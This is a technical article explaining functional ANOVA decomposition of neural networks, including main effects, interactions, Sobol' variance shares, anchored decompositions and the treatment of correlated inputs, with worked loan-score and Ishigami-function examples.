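# Functional ANOVA decomposition of neural networks: main effects, interactions and the explanation of model decisions

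## What it means to split a network's output into effects

Functional ANOVA (functional analysis of variance) is a method for writing a function of several inputs as a sum of simpler functions: a constant, one function for each input, one for each pair of inputs, one for each triple, and so on up to the full set. Statisticians developed it in the twentieth century from a technique for analysing crop trials. Machine learning researchers now use it to explain neural networks, which often predict well but have formulas too long for anyone to read. If the functions of one or two inputs account for most of what a network computes, a person can plot them.

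The demand for splitting a network's output into effects is partly practical. *Neural-ANOVA* (Limmer, Udluft and Otte, 2024) comes from Siemens, where a model that controls industrial equipment may have to pass certification. An assessor may want to confirm that the model combines inputs the way domain experts expect, and accurate predictions alone don't show that.

### The network as a function

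A neural network is a formula with many adjustable coefficients. Training sets those coefficients so that the formula's outputs match a collection of examples, and they stay fixed afterward. The trained network is an ordinary mathematical function that takes K inputs, such as the entries on a loan application, and returns one number, which is always the same for the same inputs. An analyst can treat a network with several outputs as several such functions and study them one at a time.

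Engineers faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. *Sobol’ Indices* (Owen, 2016) lists programs that compute the lift and drag of a wing, or the predicted effects of a malaria eradication strategy. The functions these programs compute usually have no simple formula, only code, which is often slow. Such a function is commonly called a black box, because anyone can give it inputs and read its outputs, but looking inside doesn't explain them.

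A network's "decision" can mean either its score or the yes-or-no answer that results from comparing the score with a threshold. The two have different decompositions.

### A table of loan scores

Suppose a bank's network takes two inputs, income and existing debt, each either low or high, and returns a score out of 100.

| | Low debt | High debt | Row average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 30 | 30 | 30 |
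| High income | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Column average | 60 | 40 | 50 |

The constant is the average of the four scores, 50. The main effect of an input is how far it moves the score from the constant, after averaging over the other input. High-income applicants average 70 and low-income applicants average 30, so the main effect of income is +20 when income is high and −20 when it is low. The main effect of debt is +10 when debt is low and −10 when it is high.

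Now try to rebuild the table from these pieces. For an applicant with high income and high debt, the constant and the two main effects give 50 + 20 − 10 = 60. The network's actual score is 50. The missing −10 is the interaction between income and debt, the part of the score that no sum of separate effects can reproduce. Here is the full accounting:

| Applicant | Constant | Income | Debt | Interaction | Score |
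| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low income, low debt | 50 | −20 | +10 | −10 | 30 |
| Low income, high debt | 50 | −20 | −10 | +10 | 30 |
| High income, low debt | 50 | +20 | +10 | +10 | 90 |
| High income, high debt | 50 | +20 | −10 | −10 | 50 |

The interaction means that high debt lowers a high-income applicant's score by 40 points but doesn't change a low-income applicant's score. The main effect of debt averages these two cases into a gap of 20 points, which no applicant in the table faces. So when the interaction is large, a main effect can be correct as an average and still be misleading about every individual.

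Leaving out the interaction can also produce the wrong decision. If the bank approves scores of 55 or more, the applicant with high income and high debt would be approved on the constant and main effects alone, which add up to 60. The network's actual score is 50, so the bank refuses the application. An explanation that used only main effects would therefore get one of the four decisions wrong.

One could also split the same table by setting both main effects to zero and putting every deviation from 50 into the interaction, and the scores would be exactly the same. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that this ambiguity is a serious problem for interpretation, because two models that compute the same function can then appear to have contradictory effects. Averaging removes the ambiguity by making each main effect average to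 zero and the interaction average to zero along every row and column, so the interaction contains only what functions of single inputs can't express.

The same subtraction works for any number of inputs, one group of inputs at a time, and each resulting term is called a component. K inputs give 2^K components, so the loan table has 4 and a network with ten inputs has 1,024. Only 56 of those 1,024 involve two inputs or fewer (the constant, ten main effects and 45 pairs), and most people who use the method hope that these 56 account for nearly all of the network's output.

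### Averages and the population behind them

Real incomes and debts are not just "low" or "high". When an input can take any value in a range, the average over it becomes an integral. Let debt be a number x₂ between 0 and 1, and suppose the network scores high-income applicants at 90 − 40x₂. If all debt levels count equally, their average score is

∫₀¹ (90 − 40x₂) dx₂ = 70,

the same 70 as in the table. The integral does what the row average did, over infinitely many columns. With more inputs, the main effect of one of them needs an integral over all the others at once. A trained network rarely offers a formula as easy to integrate as 90 − 40x₂, and much of the practical difficulty of the method comes from there.

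The effects depend on the reference distribution, which is the population of inputs used to compute the averages. The loan table gave all four kinds of applicant equal weight. Suppose instead that three quarters of applicants at each income level have low debt. The network and its four scores stay the same, but the constant rises from 50 to 55, the income effect grows from 20 to 25 points either way, and the debt effect becomes +5 for low debt and −15 for high debt. The applicant with high income and high debt still scores 50, but the decomposition of that score changes from 50 + 20 − 10 − 10 to 55 + 25 − 15 − 15.

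The two accounts differ because they compare the applicant with different reference populations, and neither is the single correct one. An analyst might choose as the reference the training data, this year's applicants, or (as mathematical papers commonly do) a uniform distribution over the allowed range of each input. An explanation that doesn't name its reference distribution is incomplete. Simple averaging causes a further problem when inputs are correlated, as income and debt surely are in practice, because it includes combinations that hardly ever occur.

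The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from the mean over the reference distribution. In the equally weighted table, the four scores lie −20, −20, +40 and 0 from the mean of 50, so the variance is (400 + 400 + 1,600 + 0) / 4 = 600. The income effect is always 20 points in size, so its variance is 400. Debt contributes 100 and the interaction another 100. These three variances add up to the total of 600, as they always do when the inputs are independent of each other, so an analyst can say that income accounts for two thirds of the variation in the scores.

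The proportions are different for the yes-or-no decision. With approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the table has a single 1, for high income with low debt, and three zeros. The same arithmetic gives a constant of 0.25 and effects of size 0.25 for income, debt and their interaction, so each accounts for a third of the variance. The interaction's share has doubled from a sixth to a third, although the network is the same. Thresholds tend to create interactions, so readers need to know which output was decomposed.

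### Explaining a model and explaining one prediction

A statement such as "income accounts for two thirds of the variance" is a global explanation, because it describes the network's behaviour over a whole population. A local explanation is an account of why one particular application got its score, which is what a refused applicant wants to know.

The variances of the components, or plots of their shapes, describe the model as a whole, and their values at one point describe a single prediction. These two descriptions can differ considerably. In the loan example, the interaction accounts for only a sixth of the variance in the scores, but it is the reason the applicant with high income and high debt is refused.

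Many explanation methods besides functional ANOVA produce a sum of contributions, but they handle interactions differently. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, compared four ways of building a global additive explanation of a non-additive model and found that they characterise the model's non-additive parts differently. The methods have much less room to differ when a model has no interactions.

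Both kinds of explanation describe the network. The +20 for high income describes how this network scores people, and it would be the same even if the network were badly wrong about who repays loans.

When the integrals over the network require too much computation, analysts usually fit a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate the network and decompose that instead. The resulting components are those of the surrogate, so they describe the network only to the extent that the two models agree.

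### From potatoes to black boxes

The statistician Ronald Fisher already had the central idea of the analysis of variance when he joined Rothamsted Experimental Station, an agricultural research institute in England, in 1919. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments" by R.A. Fisher*, traces it to Fisher's 1918 paper on inheritance, which introduced the word "variance" and divided the variance of traits such as human height among its causes. In 1923 Fisher and his colleague Mackenzie published a study of how potato varieties respond to manure. According to Speed, it contains the first published analysis of variance table, with main effects for variety and manuring and an interaction between them. Fisher also tried a model in the study in which the effects multiply instead of adding, so the concern that an interaction may depend on the scale of the output is about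 as old as the method.

Owen illustrates the potato analysis with hypothetical yields for four varieties and three fertilisers. The average yield is 123 kg, the third fertiliser adds 19.4 and the fourth variety adds 13.3, which gives a forecast of 155.7. The table's value for that combination is 145.0, so the interaction is −10.7. This is the loan calculation with more rows and columns. As the grid gets finer, in the limit the table becomes a function and the row averages become integrals.

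It is not entirely clear who first took that step. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, credits Wassily Hoeffding. Hoeffding's 1948 paper, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studied the variance of U-statistics, which are averages of a function over every possible group of m observations from a sample. But *Wassily Hoeffding*, a memoir by Nicholas Fisher and van Zwet, uses the name "Hoeffding's decomposition" for the result of an unpublished 1961 paper that splits up an arbitrary function of the observations. Probably the 1948 paper contains the ingredients and the 1961 paper states the decomposition explicitly. Some authors, including Limmer and colleagues, instead cite a 1948 paper by Hoeffding and Robbins, but that paper is about the central limit theorem for sequences of dependent variables.

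The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' arrived at the same decomposition in 1969 by a different route. According to Owen, Hoeffding broke a function into pieces, while Sobol' expanded it in elementary building blocks and then grouped the blocks that involve the same inputs. In work published in 1990 and translated into English in 1993, Sobol' turned the pieces into measures of importance. These measures, now called Sobol' indices, became standard in sensitivity analysis, the study of which inputs drive the output of a computer model. Owen gives the example of a simplified flood model with eight inputs. After 100,000 runs, components involving the river's maximal annual flow accounted for about 35% of the variance in how far the water overtops the dyke, and components involving the dyke's height for about 28%. The length of the river stretch accounted for practically none, so an engineer could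 fix it at one value.

Restricting a model to a sum of functions of few variables can reduce the data needed to fit it. In *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, Stone (1994) approximated an unknown function by a sum of functions of at most d variables each. He showed that with n observations the error of the estimate can shrink at the rate n^(−p/(2p + d)), where p measures how smooth the pieces are. The total number of variables does not appear in the exponent. If p = 2, pairs (d = 2) give a rate of n^(−1/3), and halving the error takes 8 times as much data. A single unrestricted function of ten variables (d = 10) has the rate n^(−1/7), and halving the error takes 128 times as much. However, the estimate approaches the best sum of the chosen form, which may not equal the function itself. In a follow-up, *Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products in Extended Linear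 Modeling*, Stone, Hansen and colleagues (1997) used splines (smooth curves assembled from polynomial segments) for the main effects and products of splines for the interactions.

In 2004 Giles Hooker applied the decomposition to black-box functions such as those produced by machine learning. Fisher had a limited number of plots and noisy harvests, whereas an analyst can evaluate a trained model at any input without noise. Hooker wanted to simplify these functions. As Owen describes it, his measure adds up the variance of an interaction and of every larger interaction that contains it. The sum is the variance the function would lose without them. For income and debt in the loan table, the loss is 100 out of 600.

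## The decomposition: main effects, interactions and shares of variance

The loan table was a small case of the general definition of the components. This definition assumes that the output has finite variance over the reference distribution, which is true of practically any network on a bounded range of inputs. It also assumes that the inputs are independent, which is a much stronger assumption, and most of the results below fail without it.

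### Averaging and subtracting

Let S be a subset of the K inputs and x_S the values of the inputs in it. The function m_S(x_S) is the network's average output when the inputs in S are fixed at x_S and all the others vary over the reference distribution. When S contains only income, m_S gives the row averages of the loan table. When S is the empty set ∅, m_S is the overall mean. When S contains every input, m_S is the network's output f, because no inputs remain to average over.

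The component for S is this average minus all the components that belong to smaller groups inside S:

f_S(x_S) = m_S(x_S) − Σ_{T ⊊ S} f_T(x_T).

The symbol T ⊊ S means that T runs over every subset of S except S itself. The definition is recursive, so the calculation starts with the constant and works upward:

f_∅ = m_∅

f₁ = m₁ − f_∅

f₁₂ = m₁₂ − f_∅ − f₁ − f₂

The component for the full set of inputs is f minus the components for all smaller groups, so the components always add up to f exactly.

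Substituting the first two lines into the third gives f₁₂ = m₁₂ − m₁ − m₂ + m_∅. For the applicant with high income and high debt, that is 50 − 70 − 40 + 50 = −10, the interaction found earlier. With |S| for the number of inputs in S, the general version is an alternating sum of averages:

f_S = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} m_T.

The two definitions agree because each m_T is the sum of all components f_U with U inside T. In the alternating sum, f_U therefore appears once for every T that lies between U and S. If U is smaller than S, half of these appearances have a plus sign and half a minus sign, so they cancel. Only f_S remains, and it appears once.

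The origin of this formula is as unclear as that of the decomposition. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Hoeffding and Stone, but *On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2010) presents an explicit formula for the components as new.

### Why the variances add up

Averaging a component over any one of its own inputs gives zero. For an input j in S, each subset T of S that lacks j can be paired with T ∪ {j}. Averaging m_{T ∪ {j}} over x_j gives m_T, because the inputs are independent and x_j therefore has the same distribution whatever the other inputs are. Averaging m_T over x_j leaves it unchanged, because m_T does not depend on x_j. The two terms have opposite signs in the alternating sum, so they cancel. Every subset of S belongs to one of these pairs, so the whole sum averages to zero.

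It follows that any two different components f_S and f_T are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero. Since S and T differ, one of them, say S, contains an input j that the other lacks. Averaging the product over x_j first gives zero, because f_T does not depend on x_j and f_S averages to zero over x_j.

Now subtract the constant from f, square what remains and average it. The squared components give their variances σ_S², and all the cross products vanish. So

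σ² = Σ_{S ≠ ∅} σ_S²,

which is the general form of 600 = 400 + 100 + 100 in the loan table. Dividing each σ_S² by σ² gives the variance shares, or Sobol indices. They can't be negative and they sum to one.

Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, called the introduction of these ratios "more or less evident" and considered the real advance to be a method for estimating them from values of f alone. He also noted that, for a piecewise continuous function, a share of exactly zero means the component is zero everywhere. A pair of inputs with a zero share therefore has no interaction anywhere in the chosen range.

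### Only one set of components fits

Sobol' used the zero-average property as the definition and derived the averages from it. This works because only one set of components has that property. Suppose another decomposition g also adds up to f, and each g_S depends only on x_S and averages to zero over each of its inputs. Averaging f over all inputs removes every term except the constant, so g_∅ = m_∅. Averaging over every input except x₁ leaves g_∅ + g₁ = m₁, so g₁ = f₁. The same argument then applies to the pairs, the triples and so on.

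The decomposition also never introduces an interaction that another way of writing the function would avoid. Kuo and colleagues call this property minimality. They proved that if f can be written as a sum in which no term depends on all the inputs in some set Z, then the components for Z and for every larger set containing Z are zero. For example, the decomposition of x₁x₂ + x₃ has no interaction between x₃ and any other input under any reference distribution with independent inputs.

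Minimality doesn't mean that the decomposition has the fewest possible terms. Take the product x₁x₂, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. It splits into

x₁x₂ = ¼ + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½).

When the inputs range from 0 to 1, the two main effects have variance 1/48 each and the interaction has 1/144, so main effects account for six sevenths of the variance of the product x₁x₂. If the inputs range from −1 to 1, both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all the variance. Raising x₁ never lowers the product on the first range, but on the second it raises or lowers the product depending on the sign of x₂, and these changes cancel in the average. So one can't tell how large an interaction is from the formula alone, and this would be true of a network's formula even if it were short enough to read.

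### The Ishigami function by hand

Ishigami and Homma published a small test function in 1990 that people who work on sensitivity analysis still use, Limmer and colleagues among them:

f(x) = sin x₁ + 7 sin²x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁.

The three inputs are independent and uniform between −π and π. The constants 7 and 0.1 are conventional, though the Virtual Library of Simulation Experiments also lists a version with 0.05 instead of 0.1.

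Three averages are enough to decompose it. Over the range from −π to π, sin x averages 0, sin²x averages ½, and x⁴ averages π⁴/5, or about 19.48. The overall mean is then 0 + 7 × ½ + 0 = 3.5. To get m₁, hold x₁ and average the rest:

m₁ = sin x₁ + 3.5 + 0.1 × 19.48 sin x₁ = 3.5 + 2.948 sin x₁.

Subtracting the constant leaves f₁ = 2.948 sin x₁. The coefficient is larger than the 1 in the formula's first term because the last term adds 1.948 to the average effect of x₁. The other components follow in the same way.

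| Inputs in S | Average m_S | Component f_S | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 | | |
| x₁ | 3.5 + 2.948 sin x₁ | 2.948 sin x₁ | 4.346 | 0.314 |
| x₂ | 7 sin²x₂ | 7 sin²x₂ − 3.5 | 6.125 | 0.442 |
| x₃ | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 2.948 sin x₁ + 7 sin²x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃ | 3.5 + (1 + 0.1x₃⁴) sin x₁ | 0.1(x₃⁴ − π⁴/5) sin x₁ | 3.374 | 0.244 |
| x₂, x₃ | 7 sin²x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
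| All three | f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since sin²x averages ½, the variance of f₁ is 2.948² / 2 = 4.346. The variance of sin²x is 1/8, so x₂ contributes 49/8 = 6.125. The variance of x₃⁴ is π⁸/9 − π⁸/25, and multiplying it by 0.1² and by ½ gives the pair's contribution, 0.01 × π⁸ × 8/225 = 3.374. This agrees with the formula in the documentation of OpenTURNS, a software library for uncertainty analysis. The total variance is 13.845, which COMSOL, a maker of simulation software, lists as a benchmark.

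A single prediction can also be split into these components. At x₁ = π/2 and x₂ = x₃ = 0, the function equals 1, which is the sum of the components, 3.5 + 2.948 − 3.5 − 1.948.

### An input with no main effect

The main effect of x₃ is exactly zero, so its plot is a flat line, but x₃ can still change the output substantially. Moving x₃ from 0 to π raises the output by 9.74 when x₁ is π/2 and lowers it by 9.74 when x₁ is −π/2. Averaging over x₁ cancels these changes.

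The total share of an input measures its importance with interactions included, by adding up the shares of every component that contains the input. For x₁ it is 0.314 + 0.244 = 0.558, for x₂ it is 0.442, and for x₃ it is 0.244. These sum to 1.244 because the interaction is counted for both x₁ and x₃. The closed share of a group of inputs adds up the shares of only those components whose inputs all belong to the group. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, trace the closed share to Sobol' and the total share to a 1996 paper by Homma and Saltelli.

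The total share can also be defined without using components. If we evaluate f at a random point, draw a new value for x₃ alone, and evaluate f again, half the average squared change, divided by σ², is the total share of x₃. This works because components without x₃ cancel in the difference, and each component with x₃ adds twice its variance to the average squared change. In the loan table, redrawing debt changes the score only for high-income applicants, and for them only half the time, by 40. The average squared change is 1,600 / 4 = 400, and half of that is 200. Debt's main effect and its interaction with income have variances of 100 each, which also sum to 200.

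Sobol' warned against ranking inputs by their main effects when the main effects' shares of the variance add up to much less than one. He imagined a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. If each element has a small share alone but the pair has a large one, compounds containing both probably matter.

He also worked out the error from dropping an input by fixing it at one value. This error is the mean squared difference from f divided by σ², so replacing f by its mean gives an error of 1. No fixed value gives an error below the input's total share. If the value is drawn at random, the error is more likely than not to be below three times the total share. For x₃ in the Ishigami function, fixing it at 0 gives an error of 0.381. Fixing it at about 2.10, where x₃⁴ equals its average, gives the minimum error of 0.244. Fixing it at π gives 2.44, more than twice the error of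 replacing f by its mean.

### Taylor expansions and baselines

A Taylor expansion also writes a function as a constant plus simpler terms, but it uses only the derivatives at one point. Around the origin, the expansion of the Ishigami function begins with x₁ + 7x₂² − x₁³/6. Keeping only the linear term removes x₂, although x₂ has the largest share of the variance. The input x₃ first appears in 0.1x₁x₃⁴, a term of degree five. Sobol' called this kind of analysis local sensitivity, since it describes the function near one point, while variance shares describe it over the whole input range.

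Derivatives cause a further problem for networks. Many networks use rectified linear units, which return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The resulting functions have kinks, where they have no derivative. Averages can still be computed for such functions, and averaging tends to remove the kinks. Griebel, Kuo and Sloan (2010) showed that the low-order components are typically smooth for the payoffs of financial options, which have the same kind of kink. For example, averaging max(x₁ − x₂, 0) over x₂, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, gives x₁²/2, which has no kink.

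Grouping the terms of a Taylor expansion around the origin by the inputs they involve, instead of by degree, gives the anchored decomposition with its baseline at the origin. For the Ishigami function, the terms that involve only x₁ add up to sin x₁, those with only x₂ to 7 sin²x₂, and those with both x₁ and x₃ to 0.1x₃⁴ sin x₁. The anchored decomposition uses the same alternating sum as functional ANOVA, but replaces each average m_T with the value of f when all inputs outside T are fixed at the baseline. Kuo and colleagues showed that the two are special cases of one construction, so the anchored version also has the minimality property. The anchored version doesn't require derivatives or integrals, and computing a pair's component at one point takes only four evaluations of the network.

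The weakness is that everything depends on the baseline. Take the loan applicant with high income and high debt again, who scores 50:

| Method | Constant | Income | Debt | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averages, all four applicants weighted equally | 50 | +20 | −10 | −10 |
| Baseline: low income, low debt | 30 | +60 | 0 | −40 |
| Baseline: high income, low debt | 90 | 0 | −40 | 0 |

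With the first baseline, debt has no effect by itself and lowers the score only through the interaction. Debt accounts for the entire loss of 40 points with the second baseline, and there is no interaction. The second result might be what this applicant wants to know, but neither result summarizes the population.

Anchored components vanish when one of their inputs is at its baseline, but they don't generally average to zero, so their variances needn't add up to the variance of the function. For the Ishigami function anchored at the origin, the component variances sum to 11.9, while the function's variance is 13.8. The difference comes from the correlation between sin x₁ and 0.1x₃⁴ sin x₁.

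Dropping the higher-order terms also causes a larger error in the anchored version. In *Approximation Errors in Truncated Dimensional Decompositions*, Rahman (2013) derived bounds for the expected error when the baseline is random. For the Ishigami function, keeping only the constant and the main effects gives an error of 0.244 under functional ANOVA. With a random baseline, the anchored version has an expected error four times as large, 0.975, which is hardly better than predicting the mean for every input.

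### How many inputs matter at once

As the 0.244 illustrates, when one keeps all components up to some order and drops the rest, the scaled error equals the sum of the dropped shares. No other sum of functions up to that order has a smaller error, because the dropped components are orthogonal to all such functions. Sobol' proved the error formula in response to Herschel Rabitz's suggestion that low-order interactions dominate in many mathematical models. One can test this suggestion on a particular model by estimating the low-order shares and checking how close their sum is to one.

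Two definitions of effective dimension express this as a whole number. Owen attributes both to a 1997 paper by Caflisch and colleagues, and says the tolerance is usually 1% of the variance.

- The superposition dimension is the smallest s for which the components of order s or less hold at least 99% of the variance.
- The truncation dimension is the smallest s for which the components that use only the first s inputs hold at least 99%. It depends on the order in which one lists the inputs.

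The name "truncation dimension" is confusing, because truncation usually means dropping components above a chosen order, and the superposition dimension measures how far one can do that. The truncation dimension concerns dropping inputs. For the Ishigami function, the superposition dimension is 2. The truncation dimension is 3 for any ordering of the inputs, because every input has a total share well above 1%.

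The superposition and truncation dimensions can be much further apart. Sobol' gives the example of a product of eight factors, one per input. Each factor averages 1. Two vary between 0 and 2, and the other six between 0.75 and 1.25. The two strong inputs have main-effect shares of 0.329 each and an interaction share of 0.110, while the weak inputs have main effects of 0.021 each. Main effects hold about 78% of the variance and pairs about 20%. Their sum is just short of the 99% threshold, so the superposition dimension is 3. The truncation dimension is 8, because leaving out even one weak input loses about 4% of the variance.

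A whole number is a blunt measure, and finding it exactly can require a great many shares. The mean dimension is easier to estimate. It is the average order of the components, weighted by their shares:

ν = Σ_S |S| σ_S² / σ².

*The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) describes the mean dimension as the expected number of inputs in a group drawn at random, where each group's probability equals its share of the variance. A component of order three appears in three total shares, so the mean dimension is also the sum of the K total shares, and there is no need to estimate all 2^K components. It is 1 for a function without interactions and K for a function with only a K-way interaction. The Ishigami function has a mean dimension of 1.244, the sum of the total shares found above. The product of eight factors has almost the same value, 1.24, although its formula makes the interactions look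 much stronger.

Hoyt and Owen measured the mean dimension of a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images. The network computes ten scores, one for each digit, and a final step called softmax turns them into probabilities. The mean dimensions of the ten scores ranged from 1.35 to 2.0. Hoyt and Owen concluded that the network mostly uses the pixels one, two or three at a time, and that interactions among 100 or more pixels can't matter much. With a mean of 2 and a minimum of 1, groups of 100 or more pixels can hold at most 1/99 of the variance, which supports the second conclusion.

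I would put less weight on these numbers as a description of how the network classifies digits. The calculation treats the pixels as independent, and images made by sampling each pixel separately look nothing like handwriting. A low mean dimension also doesn't make the network easy to explain, because 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs, and the variance may be spread thinly over many of them.

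## When the inputs depend on one another

Treating pixels as independent is an extreme case of a common problem. The inputs of a real network nearly always depend on one another, and then "the average score when income is high" can mean two things. An analyst can pair high incomes with the debts of the whole population, which we call independent averaging, or only with the debts that high-income applicants have, which we call conditional averaging. The two agree when the inputs are independent, which is why the choice has not come up so far.

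Suppose half of the bank's applicants have high incomes, and 80% of high-income applicants have low debt while 80% of low-income applicants have high debt. Independent averaging does not account for this link, so the effects are the same as before, with a gap of 20 points between low and high debt. Under conditional averaging, low-debt applicants average 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 90 = 78 and high-debt applicants average 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34. The gap is now 44 points, although changing an applicant's debt never changes their score by more than 40. Most people with low debt also have high incomes, so the debt effect under conditional averaging includes part of the effect of income.

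Independent averaging has a different fault. It gives half of the total weight to applicants whose income and debt are both low or both high, though they make up only a fifth of this population. If the training data contained hardly any of them, the network's scores for them could be almost anything.

### Predictions where there are no data

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied this fault in tools that shuffle one column of a dataset and record how the predictions change. Shuffling is a form of independent averaging because it keeps an input's values but breaks their link with the other inputs. If a medical model used both sex and pregnancy, such a tool would query it about pregnant men as often as about pregnant women.

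Their main simulation has ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an output that is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The inputs x₁ to x₅ all have weight 1, and x₉ has weight 1.2. Only x₁ and x₂ depend on each other. Hooker and Mentch trained a linear model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a small neural network on 2,000 observations, and ranked the inputs by how much shuffling each one increased the error. With independent inputs, the ranking was correct for all three models. When the correlation parameter for x₁ and x₂ was 0.9, these two inputs ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅ in the forest and the network, and often above x₉.

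A smaller example shows why. The output depends only on x₁, and x₂ is strongly correlated with x₁, so the data lie close to a diagonal line. Near that line, the trained forest's predictions don't depend on x₂. In the two empty corners of the square they change with x₂, because the trees can only carry over averages from the nearest data. Shuffling x₂ moves many of the test points into those corners. The resulting importance of x₂ correctly describes the forest's formula, but it has little to do with the predictions the forest makes in use.

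More data helped only partly. In a variant where x₁ and x₂ had weights of 0.8, even with 5,000 observations, both still ranked too high when the correlation was strong.

### The case for each kind of averaging

The best defence of independent averaging is a result Hooker and Mentch proved in the same paper. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the slopes of the plots it produces equal the model's coefficients, however strongly the inputs are correlated. The linear model in their simulation also kept the correct ranking at a correlation of 0.9. So the problem comes from how flexible models behave away from the data, and averaging only reveals it. Independent averaging is also the natural choice for an auditor who wants to know whether a network's formula uses an applicant's sex, because an input that the formula ignores always gets an effect of zero.

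Conditional averaging can give a main effect to an input that the function doesn't use. If f = x₁ and both inputs are standard normal with correlation r, the conditional main effect of x₂ is r·x₂. But a regulator who asks whether women get lower scores than men on average may care about the difference even if it arises entirely through income. Conditional averaging also needs the network's outputs only for applicants who could exist.

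One compromise is to shuffle an input only among values that are plausible given the other inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats Hooker's simulated test this way and finds lower importance values than with free shuffling. Part of any such drop probably comes from avoiding extrapolation, but part comes from letting the input vary less. If two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.9, knowing one leaves only 19% of the variance of the other. In a linear model, restricted shuffling would therefore give either input 19% of the importance of an independent input with the same weight, so a low value can just mean that another input carries nearly the same information.

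### The product of two correlated inputs

One decomposition uses the inputs' real distribution and still attributes nothing to an input the function ignores. Its effect is easiest to see on f = x₁x₂, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation r.

Given x₁, x₂ has mean r·x₁ and variance 1 − r², so the mean of x₂² given x₁ is r²x₁² + 1 − r². The product x₁x₂ has mean r and variance 1 + r². At r = 0, both of its main effects are zero and it is a pure interaction.

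At other values of r, conditional averaging gives m₁ = r·x₁², and subtracting the mean leaves a main effect of r(x₁² − 1). For r = 0.5, the two main effects are 0.5(x₁² − 1) and 0.5(x₂² − 1), and the remainder is 0.5 − 0.5(x₁ − x₂)². Since x² − 1 has variance 2, each main effect has variance 0.5, as does the remainder. The three variances sum to 1.5, but the variance of f is only 1.25. The two no longer match because the remainder is correlated with x₁² and x₂², which means it isn't a pure interaction.

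Hierarchical orthogonality requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its own inputs. For the pair, this means that f₁₂ must average to zero given x₁, and also given x₂. The two main effects may still be correlated with each other, since neither input is a subset of the other. Averaging the whole decomposition given x₁ then yields

r·x₁² = r + f₁(x₁) + E[f₂(x₂) | x₁],

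where the last term is the average of f₂ given x₁. Because f treats its inputs alike, try f₁ = a(x₁² − 1) and f₂ = a(x₂² − 1). The average of x₂² − 1 given x₁ is r²(x₁² − 1), so

r(x₁² − 1) = a(1 + r²)(x₁² − 1), which gives a = r/(1 + r²).

At r = 0.5 this is 0.4 instead of 0.5, because the equation removes the part of x₂'s main effect that can be predicted from x₁, which the conditional mean included.

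The covariance of x₁² − 1 and x₂² − 1 is 2r², or 0.5 here, so the main effects together have variance 0.4² × (2 + 2 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.8. The interaction has the remaining 0.45.

| Correlation r | Conditional coefficient | Hierarchical coefficient a | Variance of f | Variance of the additive part | Interaction's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 36% |
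| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.497 | 1.81 | 1.79 | 1.1% |

No other set of components satisfies the rule. Suppose a second set did, and let d₁, d₂ and d₁₂ be the differences between the two sets. The constants are equal because all the other components average to zero. The differences therefore sum to zero, so d₁₂ = −(d₁ + d₂). Since d₁₂ is uncorrelated with every function of a single input, and is itself a sum of such functions, it is uncorrelated with itself and must be zero. Then d₁(x₁) = −d₂(x₂). Every region of the plane has positive probability, so we can hold x₂ fixed and vary x₁, which shows that d₁ is constant. Since d₁ averages to zero, it is zero, and so is d₂.

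The formula x₁x₂ is the same in every row of the table, but its main effect is flat at r = 0, U-shaped at r = 0.5, and an upside-down U at r = −0.5. At r = 0.9 the inputs are nearly copies of each other, so x₁x₂ is close to x₁² and has only a small interaction. The components therefore depend on how the inputs are correlated in the reference distribution, as well as on the range of each input.

### Hooker's definition and when it works

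According to Ferrere and colleagues, the orthogonality rule was already present in Stone's work of 1994, and in 2007 Hooker turned it into an optimisation problem known as the generalized functional ANOVA. It chooses all the component functions g_S at once to minimise the average of

(f − Σ_S g_S)²

over the real distribution, subject to hierarchical orthogonality. When a decomposition exists, the minimum is zero, so the constraints alone decide how to split f.

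If the solution is unique, an input that f ignores appears in no main effect or interaction. If f is a sum of functions of single inputs, its main effects are those functions, each shifted to average zero, however the inputs depend on one another. Independent averaging also gives these curves. So if the two methods give different results for a network, the network has interactions, though these may exist only in regions without data.

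When the inputs are dependent, the components have to be found together. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) points out that the recursive calculation fails in this case. With three inputs, the equation for f₁ contains the average of f₂₃ given x₁, which need not be zero.

Dropping the interactions first can therefore change the main effects. For example, suppose f = x₂x₃ and the three inputs are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. The full decomposition assigns no effect to x₁, because f doesn't use it. The best-fitting sum of single-input functions, however, includes the small term (x₁² − 1)/18, because x₁ helps to predict the product when no interaction term is available.

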